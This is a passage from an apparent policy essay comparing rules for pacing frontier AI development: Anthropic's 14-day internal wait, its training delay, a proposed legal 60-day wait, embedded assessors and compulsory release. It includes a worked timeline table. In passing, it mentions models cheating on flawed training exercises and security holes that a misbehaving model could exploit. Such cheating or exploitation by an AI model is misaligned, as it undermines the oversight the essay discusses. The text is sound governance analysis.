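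The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of Claude before people lose control, so the waits would total 84 days. He calls this total optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that it is too high. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone but won't adopt it alone, even though he believes the danger is real.

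Amodei's position is understandable if rivals would otherwise overtake Anthropic. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's promise of 14 days, when he recommends at least 60, also shows how much competition limits what a company will do voluntarily. Competition likewise limits how far companies will follow Stix and colleagues' recommendations voluntarily.

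#### The six-week training delay

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continued, so the training run will presumably start with better methods than it would have had in November.

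The delay should also be judged by what Anthropic did with the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, some of which could have helped a misbehaving model or a thief. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which is closer to what the primer recommends than a delay in training is. It is hard for an outsider to judge how much safer any of this made Anthropic, because the number of problems fixed doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain.

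#### What a wait leaves out

A waiting period doesn't require a company to disclose anything. Outsiders can't see when training ended or what the model did during the next 14 days, so with this rule alone they have to trust the company to comply.

It can also be interpreted in different ways. Engineers who repair a flawed training exercise so that models can't cheat on it may be doing safety work, but the repair may also make the next model more capable. And a company that trains a model a little more every week can choose which week counts as the end of training. Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded assessors might later check companies' promises about pace. Without such assessors, competitors would have little reason to believe Anthropic was keeping its promise, and so little reason to make their own.

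During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, employees may use a new model for anything except capabilities research. Under the primer's proposal, nobody could use the system at all until the board had approved it.

A two-week wait, instead of the 24 hours that Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview, would give testers time to run much longer tasks, and a 60-day wait would give a government agency time to read a safety case before the model worked on its successor's training code. Amodei would also give the government the power to block internal training and deployment, and would require a new risk assessment whenever either began. These measures would turn some of Stix and colleagues' recommendations into law, going beyond the voluntary cooperation they asked for.

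### One model under different rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027, needs 60 days to prepare it for release, and wants the model to start developing its successor as soon as possible.

| Rule | When can it start on its successor? | Who must know about the model by then? |
|---|---|---|
| The primer | When the board approves that use | Staff with access, and an agency if national security is at stake |
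| Embedded assessments | Whenever the company likes | The assessors, with the public hearing in a later report |
| Brinton's rule | Early March | Everyone |
| Patel's rule | End of May | Everyone, for the previous 90 days |
| Anthropic's wait | Mid-January | Nobody outside the company |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Early March to early April | Nobody outside, unless another rule requires it |

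Brinton's rule and a 60-day wait would let the research start at about the same time in this case, but only Brinton's would let the public see the model first. If the model were too dangerous to release, Brinton's or Patel's rule would bar it from ever working on its successor, while the 60-day wait would still let it start in March. A government that feared misuse could combine the wait with assessors and confidential reports to an agency, and get much of the scrutiny that release would bring without requiring release.

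On 1 January, though, the chief executive could ask the new model to plan a campaign against a hostile senator. Neither a waiting period nor a compulsory-release rule would forbid this, because it isn't research, and GovAI's assessors would be studying the agents rather than the chief executive's requests. A usage policy could forbid it, and an assessor allowed to compare the logs with that policy might notice the request.
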